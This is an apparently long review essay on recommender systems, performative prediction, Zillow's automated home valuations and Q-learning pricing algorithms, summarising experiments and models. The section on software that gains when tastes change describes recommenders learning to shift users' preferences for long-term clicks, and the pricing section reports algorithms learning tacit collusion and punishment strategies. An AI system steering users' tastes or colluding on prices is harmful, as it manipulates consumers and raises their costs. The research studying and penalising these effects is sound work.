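In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments on what happens when a recommender's predicted rating is wrong. In two of them, participants rated a television programme they had just watched and saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them. The researchers had set some of these predictions too high or too low. Participants' own ratings moved towards the number they saw. The effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was, and the third experiment showed that it varied with the size of the distortion.

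This goes beyond the MovieLens result because the participants had already watched the programme, so they did not need a prediction to know whether they liked it. Psychologists call this pattern anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have recently seen.

It is less clear that the participants enjoyed the programme more. The prediction may instead have changed how they used the rating scale. Someone undecided between three stars and four may choose four after seeing a prediction of four and a half, even if she enjoyed the programme no more than she would have otherwise.

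A second paper, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), partly answers this objection by measuring responses in dollars. Adomavicius and colleagues assigned random ratings to songs and found that the ratings affected what participants would pay, even after accounting for their preferences. Adding errors to real recommendations had the same effect. A dollar has a clearer meaning than a star, so a vague scale is a less convincing explanation. But people are also unsure how much a song is worth to them, and a number on the screen can influence that guess.

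Anchoring can also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but she gives it four because she saw that the software predicted five. The software's recorded error is one star when it should be two. Her rating then enters the data for later predictions, creating a feedback loop that partly confirms the original error. This counts against the view that the software only transmits preferences, since it helped shape the preference it passes on.

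### Advice that is hard to ignore

A recommendation can also change what a person chooses without changing their beliefs or tastes, if going against it could lead to blame or regret. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their examples are judges and doctors, who may get into trouble if they overrule an algorithm and turn out to be wrong. They also draw on the psychology of regret and loss, which could apply to a holiday booking.

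Suppose Nora is choosing between a chain hotel and a small guesthouse. If the guesthouse is good and she books the chain, she misses $40 worth of enjoyment. If the guesthouse is bad and she books it, she loses $60 worth. She should book the guesthouse as long as the chance that it is bad is no higher than

40 / (40 + 60) = 40%.

She puts the chance at 30%, so she books it. Now suppose the website recommends the chain. She has taken this into account and still puts the chance at 30%, but she would be so annoyed with herself for ignoring good advice that a bad guesthouse would cost her another $60 worth of regret. Her limit falls to

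40 / (40 + 60 + 60) = 25%,

and she books the chain.

Nora now relies too much on the recommendation, because she ignores what she knows about the guesthouse. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that people use their own information. A choice like Nora's is a failure for the transmission claim even if the website is honest and her tastes never change. She still prefers to take a chance on the guesthouse, and would do so if nobody had advised her. This result is theoretical, and how much shoppers regret ignoring a recommender is still unknown.

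### The effect of a good playlist

Accurate recommendations can affect how people relate to a field such as music. Lee and Johar ran eleven experiments on whether personalised content affects how willing people are to talk about the subject. The most careful experiment used Spotify's Discover Weekly, a playlist of new songs that the company picks for each listener.

The researchers asked 234 Spotify users to submit their playlists and paired those with similar tastes. One person in each pair listened to eight clips from their own playlist. The other listened to the same clips, knowing that the playlist was meant for somebody else. Because both heard the same music, differences between songs cannot explain the result. Afterwards, in what seemed to be a separate study, everyone said how much they would enjoy talking about music and other things.

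Among people who did not see music as an important part of their identity, those who heard their own playlist were more willing to talk about music than those who did not, while among people who identified strongly with music, those who heard their own playlist were less willing. People who identified more with music were generally more willing to discuss it, but this link was only about half as strong among those who heard their own playlist.

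Lee and Johar explain this by two opposing effects. A personalised playlist makes music more enjoyable, but it also makes people less confident in their knowledge, because the software has done the exploring for them. Casual listeners care more about the enjoyment. Devoted fans want to come across as knowledgeable, so the loss of confidence matters more to them. Other experiments in the series support parts of this account. In one with short videos, personalised content lowered both groups' confidence in their knowledge.

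The design can't separate the effect of knowing the playlist was theirs from the effect of how well the songs fit the listeners, because people also liked the songs on their own playlist more and recognised more of them. The benefit for casual listeners may also be limited. In another experiment, Lee and Johar asked users how likely they were to post news about their favourite musician. Personalised playlists made frequent listeners less willing to do so and had no effect on the others.

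Spotify could transmit everyone's musical preferences perfectly and still have this effect, so describing a playlist as transmitting preferences is at best incomplete. However, immediately after a short listening session, Lee and Johar measured people's intention to talk about music. They did not find that anyone wanted to hear different music, or less of it.

### Software that gains when tastes change

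Computer scientists worry about tastes for another reason, which is that changing them could pay. A recommender that tries to get as many clicks as possible over a long period may do better if its users become easier to please. Suppose a man clicks on 30% of the jazz documentaries that a service shows him and 20% of the celebrity gossip. If he watched gossip for three evenings, he would develop a taste for it and click on 60% from then on. Showing one item an evening for ten evenings gives the following totals:

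- Ten documentaries bring in 10 × 0.3 = 3 clicks on average.
- Ten gossip items bring in 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.6 = 4.8 clicks.

Software that optimises only for tonight will show him a documentary, while software that learns to maximise the ten-day total will show him gossip. Nobody programmed it to change his taste, and it need not even model his taste.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They propose that companies use past data to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before switching it on. Companies could then penalise the recommender for moving preferences outside a range they consider safe, which could be based on how preferences would have changed without the recommender's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour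 and still kept users engaged.

The researchers built changeable tastes into the simulated users, so the simulations show that a system could profit from shifting preferences if real people's tastes change in the same way. Testing that requires experiments with real people, who may get bored with gossip after seeing it repeatedly. The argument also applies only to software that plans over a long period. A recommender that predicts the next click has no such incentive, though it may change tastes by accident.

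In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and made its recommendations either politically balanced or slanted. The slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' views about policy. This counts against the idea that a recommender can easily change what people think over a short period, but it doesn't rule out effects from longer exposure. Opinions on policy may also be firmer than tastes in entertainment, where people often have no settled view.

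### Four explanations for one click

When Nora clicks on the Danish series, the streaming service records her account, the title, the position on the page and the time. The record would be the same under at least four explanations of why she clicked.

| What changed | Why Nora clicked | How to test for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | She noticed a series she would have missed | Show the title to some people without recommending it |
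| Information | She learned that the series would probably suit her | Ask what people expect before and after the recommendation, and vary the predicted rating |
| Default | It was easier to accept the service's pick than to reject it | Give everyone the same titles and information, and vary only which title the service preselects |
| Taste | She came to like a kind of series that she had not liked before | Withdraw the recommendations and see what people choose weeks later |

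All four explanations predict that people will click more on what the service recommends, so more click data won't distinguish between them. They differ in what they predict once the recommendations stop. If the service had only caught Nora's attention or preselected the series, she should go back to her old habits. If it gave her information, she should keep what she learned about this series but judge unrelated programmes as before. If it changed her taste, she should also choose differently among things the service never recommended, including on other services.

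A good experiment would randomly assign people to separate groups whose recommendations draw attention to items, give information about them, or set a default, along with a group that gets no recommendations. After a few months, everyone would choose from the same list, in random order, with full descriptions and no predicted ratings. Differences between the groups would be much better evidence that recommendations had changed what people want than anything in the click record.

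The existing studies cover parts of this design. Ursu's hidden-name advertisements isolate the effort of looking further down a list, and the MovieLens experiment partly separates attention from information. The rating experiments come closest to measuring taste, but participants gave their ratings right after the programme, with the misleading number fresh in their minds. So there is strong evidence that recommendations change what people choose, but only suggestive, short-term evidence that they change what people want.

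Researchers can also hold tastes fixed. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants' earnings depended on finding products that suited them. When everyone had the same tastes, average ratings helped people find better products and earn more. When participants belonged to types with different tastes, average ratings left overall earnings unchanged but shifted money towards the type that the early ratings happened to favour. Ratings can thus benefit some consumers at the expense of others by changing the information they have, without changing their tastes.

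Even a lasting difference between the groups could arise because recommendations helped people discover tastes they already had. Nora, for example, may have found out that she likes Danish crime series only by watching one. Aridor and colleagues found that MovieLens users were less uncertain about films that resembled ones they had already watched, which suggests that people learn about their tastes from experience. To rule this out, a researcher would have to look at things that people already know well. Suppose Nora had watched a whole season and given it two stars, and the service then kept recommending the series to her for months. If her rating rose to four while similar viewers who did not see the recommendations stayed at two, it would be hard to argue that she had merely learned what the series was like.

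## Do recommendations and predictions reshape the market as a whole?

If a streaming service recommends a Danish crime series to a million people, it may help the series get a second season, while a quiz show that loses those viewers goes off the air. This can happen even if nobody's taste changes. To see such effects, researchers have to add up everyone's choices and follow what happens when the software uses the totals as new data.

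### A lead of four copies

Suppose two equally good crime novels, *North* and *South*, come out on the same day. In the first week a shop recommends neither, and by chance 52 people buy *North* and 48 buy *South*. The shop then recommends whichever novel has sold more in total. Each week after that, 40 of the 100 buyers follow the recommendation, and the other 60 split evenly between the two novels.

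| Weeks with the recommender | Total sales of *North* | Total sales of *South* | *North*'s share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| 1 | 122 | 78 | 61% |
| 4 | 332 | 168 | 66% |
| 9 | 682 | 318 | 68% |

*North*'s lead has grown from four copies to 364. Its share will keep rising towards 70% but won't pass it, because 30 people a week still choose *South* for themselves. If three of *North*'s first buyers had picked *South* instead, *South* would now have the 68% share. As with the kettle shop's best-seller rule, the lead is no evidence of learning or of quality, but a publisher who saw these figures would probably still ask for a sequel to *North*.

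The gap grows because the shop recommends only the leading novel. If it recommended each novel in proportion to past sales, 20.8 of the 40 recommendations in the second week would go to *North* on average. With its 30 independent buyers, *North* would sell 50.8 of the 100 copies, and its share would fall back towards half. A feedback loop can therefore widen or shrink a chance difference, depending on how strongly the software responds to past sales.

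*Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm*, a report by Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025) published by the Norwegian competition authority, uses the term "popularity bias" for the tendency to recommend already popular products too often. The report notes that this bias can arise even if the platform doesn't mean to favour anything. New products are especially exposed to it. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) used a mathematical model and simulations to show that common recommenders can make sales less diverse, because software that learns from sales and ratings has little data on products that few people have bought. They also found that the recommenders could lead each person to products new to them while making the market as a whole less diverse.

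### Variety for each person and for the market

A simple example shows how that last result can happen. Suppose ten people each listen to one podcast, and no two listen to the same one. A recommender then leads everyone to spend half their listening time on an eleventh, a hit show. Each person now listens to two podcasts instead of one, but the largest show's share of all listening has risen from a tenth to half.

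The reverse is also possible. If the ten people all split their time between the same two hits, a personalised recommender might find each of them a different show they like enough to drop both hits. Each person then listens to one podcast instead of two, and the audience spreads across ten shows.

Field experiments have found that recommenders can either reduce or increase diversity across a market. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, summarise two of them. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found in a randomised experiment in online retail that recommenders may reduce the diversity of total sales without necessarily reducing the variety each customer buys. Holtz and co-authors (2020) found that personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify may narrow what each user listens to while increasing the variety across users.

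These findings are compatible because a recommender can send many people to the same products or to different ones. A personalised list also usually increases diversity compared with a list of bestsellers, but may reduce it compared with no list. At Netflix, where targeting helps moderately popular titles most, personalisation probably spreads viewing more widely than a single list of hits would. An experiment lasting a few weeks can also miss a feedback loop that develops over years as publishers and producers decide what to make next.

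Garcia Pires and colleagues argue that if a recommender concentrates attention on a few products, their sellers face less competition and can charge more. But spreading attention more widely doesn't guarantee low prices. They cite Kaye's finding that personalised hotel listings help travellers discover obscure hotels and also allow hotels to charge more. This makes sense, because a guest who has found the hotel she wants is less likely to switch to another to save $10. In theoretical work by Garcia Pires and colleagues, recommendations of similar products lower prices in established mass markets but raise them in young, niche markets.

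Rankings can also change which sellers compete. The British competition authority restricted Amazon's choice of which seller's offer appears in the "Buy Box", the panel from which most customers buy. According to a 2025 study that Garcia Pires and colleagues describe, sellers with weaker rankings then left the markets for top-rated products and moved into lower-rated niches. Another 2025 study found that Amazon's bias towards its own products in the Buy Box did not substantially deter sellers from entering overall. Garcia Pires and colleagues suggest that the moves between niches may explain why so few sellers seem to leave. A count of sellers on the whole platform would not show these moves.

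### Predictions that change what they predict

When a recommender puts a series at the top of Nora's page because it predicts she will like it, she becomes more likely to watch it. Sociologists call this performativity, the power of a model or prediction to change what it describes. Callon argued that economics helps to make the markets it studies. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie similarly argued that financial models influence prices rather than just record them. When traders used a formula to calculate what an option should cost, their trades moved real prices towards the formula's.

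*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change how people act and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that forecasters can account for the effects of their own forecasts.

Suppose a navigation app announces every morning how many drivers will take the coast road. If it announces a number *p*, some people stay away to avoid the traffic, and the number who turn up is

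800 − 0.6*p*.

If the app forecasts 800 drivers, only 320 turn up. But a forecast of 500 brings exactly 500, so it is correct even though everybody has heard it. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one such forecast exists as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits and doesn't jump as the forecast changes.

Even without the formula, the app can find this number by announcing the previous day's count each day. If it starts with 800, it will then announce 320, 608, 435, 539 and so on, getting closer to 500. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, in the opposite direction. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, the multiplier would be 1.2 and the errors would grow.

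Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended this reasoning to machine learning in 2020, and called the new framework performative prediction. Companies often retrain a model on the data that came in while the previous version was running. Under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a single model if

εβ / γ < 1.

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β measures how much that shift affects the training calculation, and γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. This fraction plays the same role as the 0.6 in the traffic example. If people react weakly enough to the model, each round of retraining changes it less than the last.

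Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They compare such models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. A program that predicts *North* will get 70% of each week's sales, and therefore recommends it, will be right every week. It would have been just as right about *South* if *South* had started with more sales, but a company that checks only whether its predictions come true will not discover this.

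A video platform can therefore predict well either by learning what its viewers already like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For instance, it could reward creators who make the same kind of video every week, so that their audiences' viewing becomes more regular. Only learning is consistent with the neutral-tool view of algorithms as a means of transmission.

### How much an operator can change

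Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure steering. Performative power is the largest average change in participants' behaviour that the operator can cause with the actions open to it:

P = sup<sub>f ∈ F</sub> (1/|U|) Σ<sub>u ∈ U</sub> E[dist(z(u), z<sub>f</sub>(u))]

U is the set of participants, |U| is their number, and F is the set of actions the firm could take. For each participant u, z(u) is what she does now and z<sub>f</sub>(u) is what she would do if the firm took action f. The function "dist" measures how much the two differ, E averages over chance, and "sup" picks out the largest result among the possible actions.

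Suppose the kettle shop currently lists A first. Each shopper counts as 1 if a change to the page would change what she buys and 0 if it wouldn't. Reversing the order changes what 60 of the 100 shoppers buy, so the average is 0.6. If the shop stops selling A, those 60 buy B and the 20 who insist on A leave without a kettle, so the average is 0.8. The shop's performative power is 0.6 if it can only reorder the page, and at least 0.8 if it can also remove products. The result depends on which actions an investigator includes.

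Researchers can rarely test every action a platform could take, but testing one is enough to set a lower bound on its performative power, since the largest effect must be at least as large as any particular effect. A platform can normally swap the first two items in a list, so one such bound is the causal effect of ranking position, which is how much an item's consumption changes when the platform moves it from first place to second. The platform's performative power may be higher, because another action might have a larger effect and because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

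This holds only if what each participant consumes depends on what she sees and not on what others see. If readers recommend novels to their friends, changing the page for everyone might have a much larger effect than an experiment that changes it for some people suggests, or a smaller one if the friends' advice counteracts the ranking. The condition is reasonable for clicks on search results over short periods, because people don't usually see each other's clicks.

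Hardt and colleagues apply the method to an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from second place to first increased clicks per showing by 0.0048, or 21%, from an average of about 0.023. They also show, in a simple theoretical model, that a monopoly has the most performative power, that the ability to personalise increases this power, and that competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce it to zero.

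A firm can have great performative power without doing harm. A shop that moves the better kettle to the top may change as many purchases as one that moves the worse kettle there. The measure is also compatible with attribution, since it describes what a firm can do by changing its algorithm.

### Swapping search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of position in web search without help from the search companies. They wrote a Chrome extension, which 85 people used over five months from September 2023. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension briefly hid the page while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. Some arrangements left the page unchanged, while others swapped two of the top three ordinary results or hid advertisements and shopping boxes (panels of products with pictures and prices).

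The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. If someone repeated a search, the extension showed the same arrangement. The researchers ignored each participant's first four days, in case people behaved differently because they had just joined a study. They collected 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, almost all of them on Google.

In the usual order, Google's top result got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. The effect seemed even larger on Bing, but there were only about 600 Bing searches.

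The extension could hide parts of a page but could not add any. To estimate the effect of adding a shopping box, the researchers therefore used searches where Google normally shows one. They took the page with the box hidden as the starting point and treated the ordinary page as the result of adding it.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the top result loses |
| --- | --- |
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
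| Add the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add both and move the result down one place | 66% |

These figures are less certain than those for simple swaps, because only about 3% of the clicks came from pages with a shopping box.

The combined changes resemble what the European Commission fined Google for doing to rival price-comparison sites. (The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.) Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a rough calculation of what such changes could mean for a rival site. Suppose 80% of its visitors come from Google, and 70% of those come when it is one of the top two results. The researchers reduce the 66% effect by a fifth, because second place should matter less than first. Google could then redirect

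0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic. This calculation shows why a large effect on clicks is not enough for power over a business, which must also depend on the search engine for many of its visitors.

Rearranging the results changed what people clicked, so their clicks did not depend only on fixed preferences. Relevance also mattered, since Google's usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. A search engine that ranked purely by clicks could still have trouble detecting this, because the top result got the most clicks in every arrangement. Whichever result it first placed at the top would seem to deserve its position, much as *North* did.

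The researchers recruited people they knew or contacted personally, so the participants may not represent search users in general. But the European Commission reported a similar effect in Britain for a result that moved down two places. The results also hold only if a swap on one search doesn't affect what people do on the next. A permanent change could have a different effect, since users who kept finding the best result in second place might learn to look there or try another search engine. The Commission's case file describes an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because of the effect on users. The experiment also measured clicks rather than purchases. On Expedia, a hotel's position affected whether customers clicked on it, but not whether they booked it once they had clicked.

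### When a website values every house

Zillow, an American property website, publishes automated estimates, called Zestimates, of the value of about 104 million homes. Sellers can check a home's Zestimate before setting an asking price, and buyers see it next to that price. Zillow then uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for the same home and similar homes nearby, creating a feedback loop in which researchers can observe each step. The Zestimate also shows a limited kind of adaptive agency, since new sales change its output without anyone having to revise each estimate.

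To measure the loop, Fu and colleagues collected data on some 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Comparing homes with high and low Zestimates wouldn't isolate the effect of the estimate, because a home with a high one may also have a beautiful garden. The researchers instead used three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019, which made the estimates jump although the houses had not changed. This method assumes that buyers and sellers didn't change how they valued the same features at the same times.

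A Zestimate that was 1% higher before a home went on the market raised the asking price by 0.733%. For a $300,000 home, a $3,000 increase in the estimate leads the seller to ask for about $2,200 more. Once the asking price is fixed, another 1% on the Zestimate raises the sale price by only 0.081%, or about $240. The estimated effect on sale prices is also less certain. It is based on 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and it shrinks to 0.054%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the researchers leave out one of the three changes to the algorithm.

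Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 homes sold between 2017 and 2019 and found that people relied on the Zestimate more when other information about a home was harder to process.

In *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude that poor neighbourhoods gain more than rich ones from Zestimates, Zillow's estimates of home values, even though the estimates tend to be less accurate in poor neighbourhoods. They argue that sellers who are unsure what a home is worth may accept a low offer too soon. An estimate gives them the confidence to wait for a buyer who values the home more, and both sides benefit from the better match. Because people in poor neighbourhoods start with more uncertainty, even a rough estimate helps them.

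The researchers used data on 4,027 homes in Pittsburgh to model the housing market without Zestimates. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, Zestimates raised sellers' profits by 4.78% in poorer neighbourhoods and 4.21% in wealthier ones. Buyers' surplus rose by 9.09% and 7.26% respectively. The release gives an overall average of 5.94% for buyers, which is lower than both figures, so the direction of the difference between neighbourhoods is more trustworthy than its size. Some sellers also lost out, as only 44% of homes brought their sellers a higher profit when the Zestimate was too low.

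### Do the errors grow?

Suppose Zillow overestimates a house's value, and the seller asks for too much. If a buyer pays that price, Zillow's software may raise its estimates for the houses next door, and the error could spread to other houses on the street.

*Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* suggests that buyers correct part of the error in Zestimates, Zillow's estimates of home values. Sellers whose Zestimates were too high asked too much, and on average they later cut the price by 2% and waited three more days for a sale. But they still sold for more than owners of similar homes whose Zestimates were too low.

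Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparable homes and raised their Zestimates by 20% on average. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Each step in the feedback between Zestimates and prices passed on only part of the error. Zillow also averages over many comparable homes, so estimates that are too high and too low partly cancel out. But the simulation gave every home a fixed price that it would fetch without the Zestimate, which kept pulling prices back. If real buyers had no such independent idea of value, errors might last longer.

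The researchers therefore looked for a similar pattern in real sales. When the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, homes already on the market sold for unusually high prices relative to their asking prices in some postcodes, and unusually low prices in others. The researchers tried to remove the effect of lasting changes in demand, such as a new preference for larger homes. Homes listed in May and June then sold for nearly 5% more in the first group of postcodes than in the second, but the gap had disappeared by the end of the year.

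Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, agree that a mistake about a single home fades, but they are more worried about how accurate the software appears to be. Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 if nobody had seen an estimate, and Zillow values it at $320,000.

| Weight that buyers and sellers give the estimate | Sale price | Recorded error | True error |
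| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $300,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 15% | $303,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 |
| 50% | $310,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $320,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

As with the anchored film ratings, the more people rely on the estimate, the more accurate it looks. Zillow publishes a confidence range around each Zestimate, and the range narrows as recorded errors shrink. Buyers and sellers may then trust the estimate more, which reduces the recorded errors further. In Malik and Manzoor's model, this can continue until sale prices match the estimates exactly and have nothing to do with what people would otherwise have paid. Some homes would sell for too much and others for too little, so the problem would not show up as a general housing bubble.

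The 15% in the table is Malik and Manzoor's estimate of how much people relied on Zestimates. They also cite a June 2021 update, after which Zillow's average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41% but its published ranges widened. This could mean the old ranges were too narrow, though Zillow may also have changed how it calculated them. Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that the episode doesn't confirm their model. The model assumes that people take Zillow's stated confidence at face value and that Zillow does nothing to correct it.

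The COVID-19 study can't settle this dispute because it compared average prices between groups of postcodes, and the errors that worry Malik and Manzoor would mostly cancel out in an average. A better test would be whether the sale prices of nearly identical homes vary more in places where people rely heavily on Zestimates.

### Buyers who never used an algorithm

Investors who value houses with software don't usually publish their estimates. A private prediction can still move a market if somebody spends money based on it, although Grunberg and Modigliani treated private predictions as having no effect on events. In *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, Raymond (2025) studied this in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee, where counties switched from paper property records to databases at different times. Valuation software needs records that a computer can read, so each switch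 made the software cheaper to use in that county.

After the switch, investors who used algorithms entered the market and came to account for about 2% of all home sales. Minority-owned homes had sold for 5.8% less than similar White-owned homes in the same neighbourhood before the switch, and sold for 3.2% less afterwards. The algorithmic investors bought a disproportionate number of minority-owned homes and on average paid as much for them as for comparable White-owned homes.

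Investors bought too few homes to explain the whole drop in the gap. Most of it came from people buying a home to live in, among whom the gap fell from 5.5% to 3.3%. Raymond attributes this mainly to competition. If an investor's software values a house at $250,000 and the investor bids that much, a family that wants the house has to bid more, even though it has never seen the valuation. The gap narrowed mainly for homes whose records were already digital, and much less for other homes in the same counties, so a general change in attitudes is an unlikely explanation.

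Human buyers had probably been undervaluing minority owners' homes. The original gap remained after Raymond accounted for interior and exterior photographs, and investors did not earn lower margins on homes bought from minority owners, as would be expected if the software had missed hidden faults and caused them to overpay. The algorithms did not simply pass on the market's existing valuations, as transmission would require, though the investors had chosen to use the algorithms and placed the bids.

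Investors who relied on human judgement stayed in the market and bought more of the homes that were hard for software to value. Prices for those homes rose by 4%, although algorithmic investors bought relatively few of them. Prices across the market rose by about 3%, with increases of 5% for minority-owned homes and 2% for White-owned homes. This benefited existing homeowners, especially minority owners, but made first homes more expensive.

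## Can pricing algorithms raise prices without anyone deciding to?

The software that property investors used in Georgia and Tennessee changed house prices because people based their bids on its valuations. A pricing algorithm can set prices without a person acting on its calculations. If two competing shops both use one, each program reacts to the other's prices, and the shops may end up with prices that neither chose.

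Suppose Olive and Sam sell similar umbrellas on opposite sides of a square. At $20 each, they split the customers and make a good profit. If Olive cuts her price to $19, she takes many of Sam's customers until he cuts his, and they may keep undercutting each other until little profit is left. Both would be better off staying at $20. They can't legally agree to keep that price, but they might keep it without communicating if each expects a cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. It leads to a supracompetitive price, meaning one higher than independent competition would produce.

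### How a program learns what to charge

Most research on whether software can learn to do this uses Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries actions and increasingly repeats those that turn out well. The program keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, such as "yesterday both sellers charged $20", and each column stands for a price it could charge next. The number in a cell estimates the seller's total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates one cell:

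new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here, s is the situation, a is the price the program charged, π is the profit it made, and s′ is the situation that follows. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the row for s′. The learning rate α determines how much the latest result counts. The discount factor δ is less than 1, so future profit counts for less than profit today.

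Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Both sellers charged $20 yesterday, and Olive's program currently has an estimate of 200 for both charging $20 again and cutting to $19. The table shows how each estimate changes if the program tries that price.

| | Charge $20 | Charge $19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit today | 15 | 25 |
| Best estimate in the next situation | 210 | 170 |
| Profit today + 0.95 × best estimate | 214.5 | 186.5 |
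| New estimate | 202.2 | 198.0 |

Cutting the price to $19 earns more today, but Olive's program lowers its estimate of the cut's value because the next situation is worth less: Sam's program has tended to respond to $19 by cutting its own price. Olive's program can therefore learn to avoid undercutting, although nobody told it to. Sam's program is learning at the same time, so its response may change, and neither program is guaranteed to settle on a good strategy.

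### An experiment with two sellers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. The two products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper seller did not take every customer. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more that period by changing its own price, was about 1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, was about 1.93.

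The programs could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Their memory held only the two prices from the previous period, so each table covered 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and had 3,375 cells. The programs could not communicate, started with no information about demand, and had no instructions to collude.

At first, the programs chose prices at random. The chance of a random choice then declined as e<sup>−βt</sup>, where t is the number of periods so far. In the main experiment, β was 0.000004, so the chance was 37% after 250,000 periods and about 2% after a million. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions.

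To measure how close the sellers came to monopoly, they used the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If a seller would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, and actually earns 18, the profit gain is (18 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.8. The seller has captured 80% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

The average profit gain in the main experiment was 0.85. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when the researchers varied the speed of learning and the amount of exploration. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, groups of four or more almost never colluded without communicating.

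Calvano and colleagues did not count high prices alone as collusion, because sellers may charge too much by mistake. They took pairs of programs that had settled and forced one to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their own tables again. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded with a price of about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had undercut lost more during this price war than it had gained from the cut. At a starting price of 1.78, its net loss averaged 3–4% of its discounted profits.

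Economists call such a response punishment. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish, and they priced almost competitively. Prices were also close to competitive when future profit counted for little, because punishment could not then deter anyone. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain was only 0.16.

These experiments give unusually clear evidence of adaptive agency because researchers can read the tables. At the start, the programs respond to any pair of prices at random. By the end, they reliably respond to a given pair with a particular price that nobody chose or wrote into the program.

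### Ninety-seven years of hourly prices

Q-learning is slow because it updates only one cell at a time. A session took 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tested. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 97 years for that many.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But a program trained against one rival may do worse against another. When the researchers paired the trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. With more training, the gain recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that could still take years if prices are set hourly.

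It is also unclear how many firms use anything like this method. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in pricing, and cites work in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they explored enough. However, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. The term covers many methods, and the description comes from the sellers.

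The market in the experiment was also simple. Calvano and colleagues tested changes in demand, unequal costs and a rival that entered and left at random, but only one at a time, and a real shop may face all of them at once. When the rival entered and left, the profit gain fell below 0.6 and undercutting became profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that more advanced programs, which use neural networks instead of a table, can also set prices above the competitive level, so the result does not depend on the table.

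### Punishment or unfinished learning?

High prices can last because undercutting would set off a costly response, or because the programs have never learned a profitable way to undercut. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), the first case is usually called "genuine" collusion and the second "spurious" collusion.

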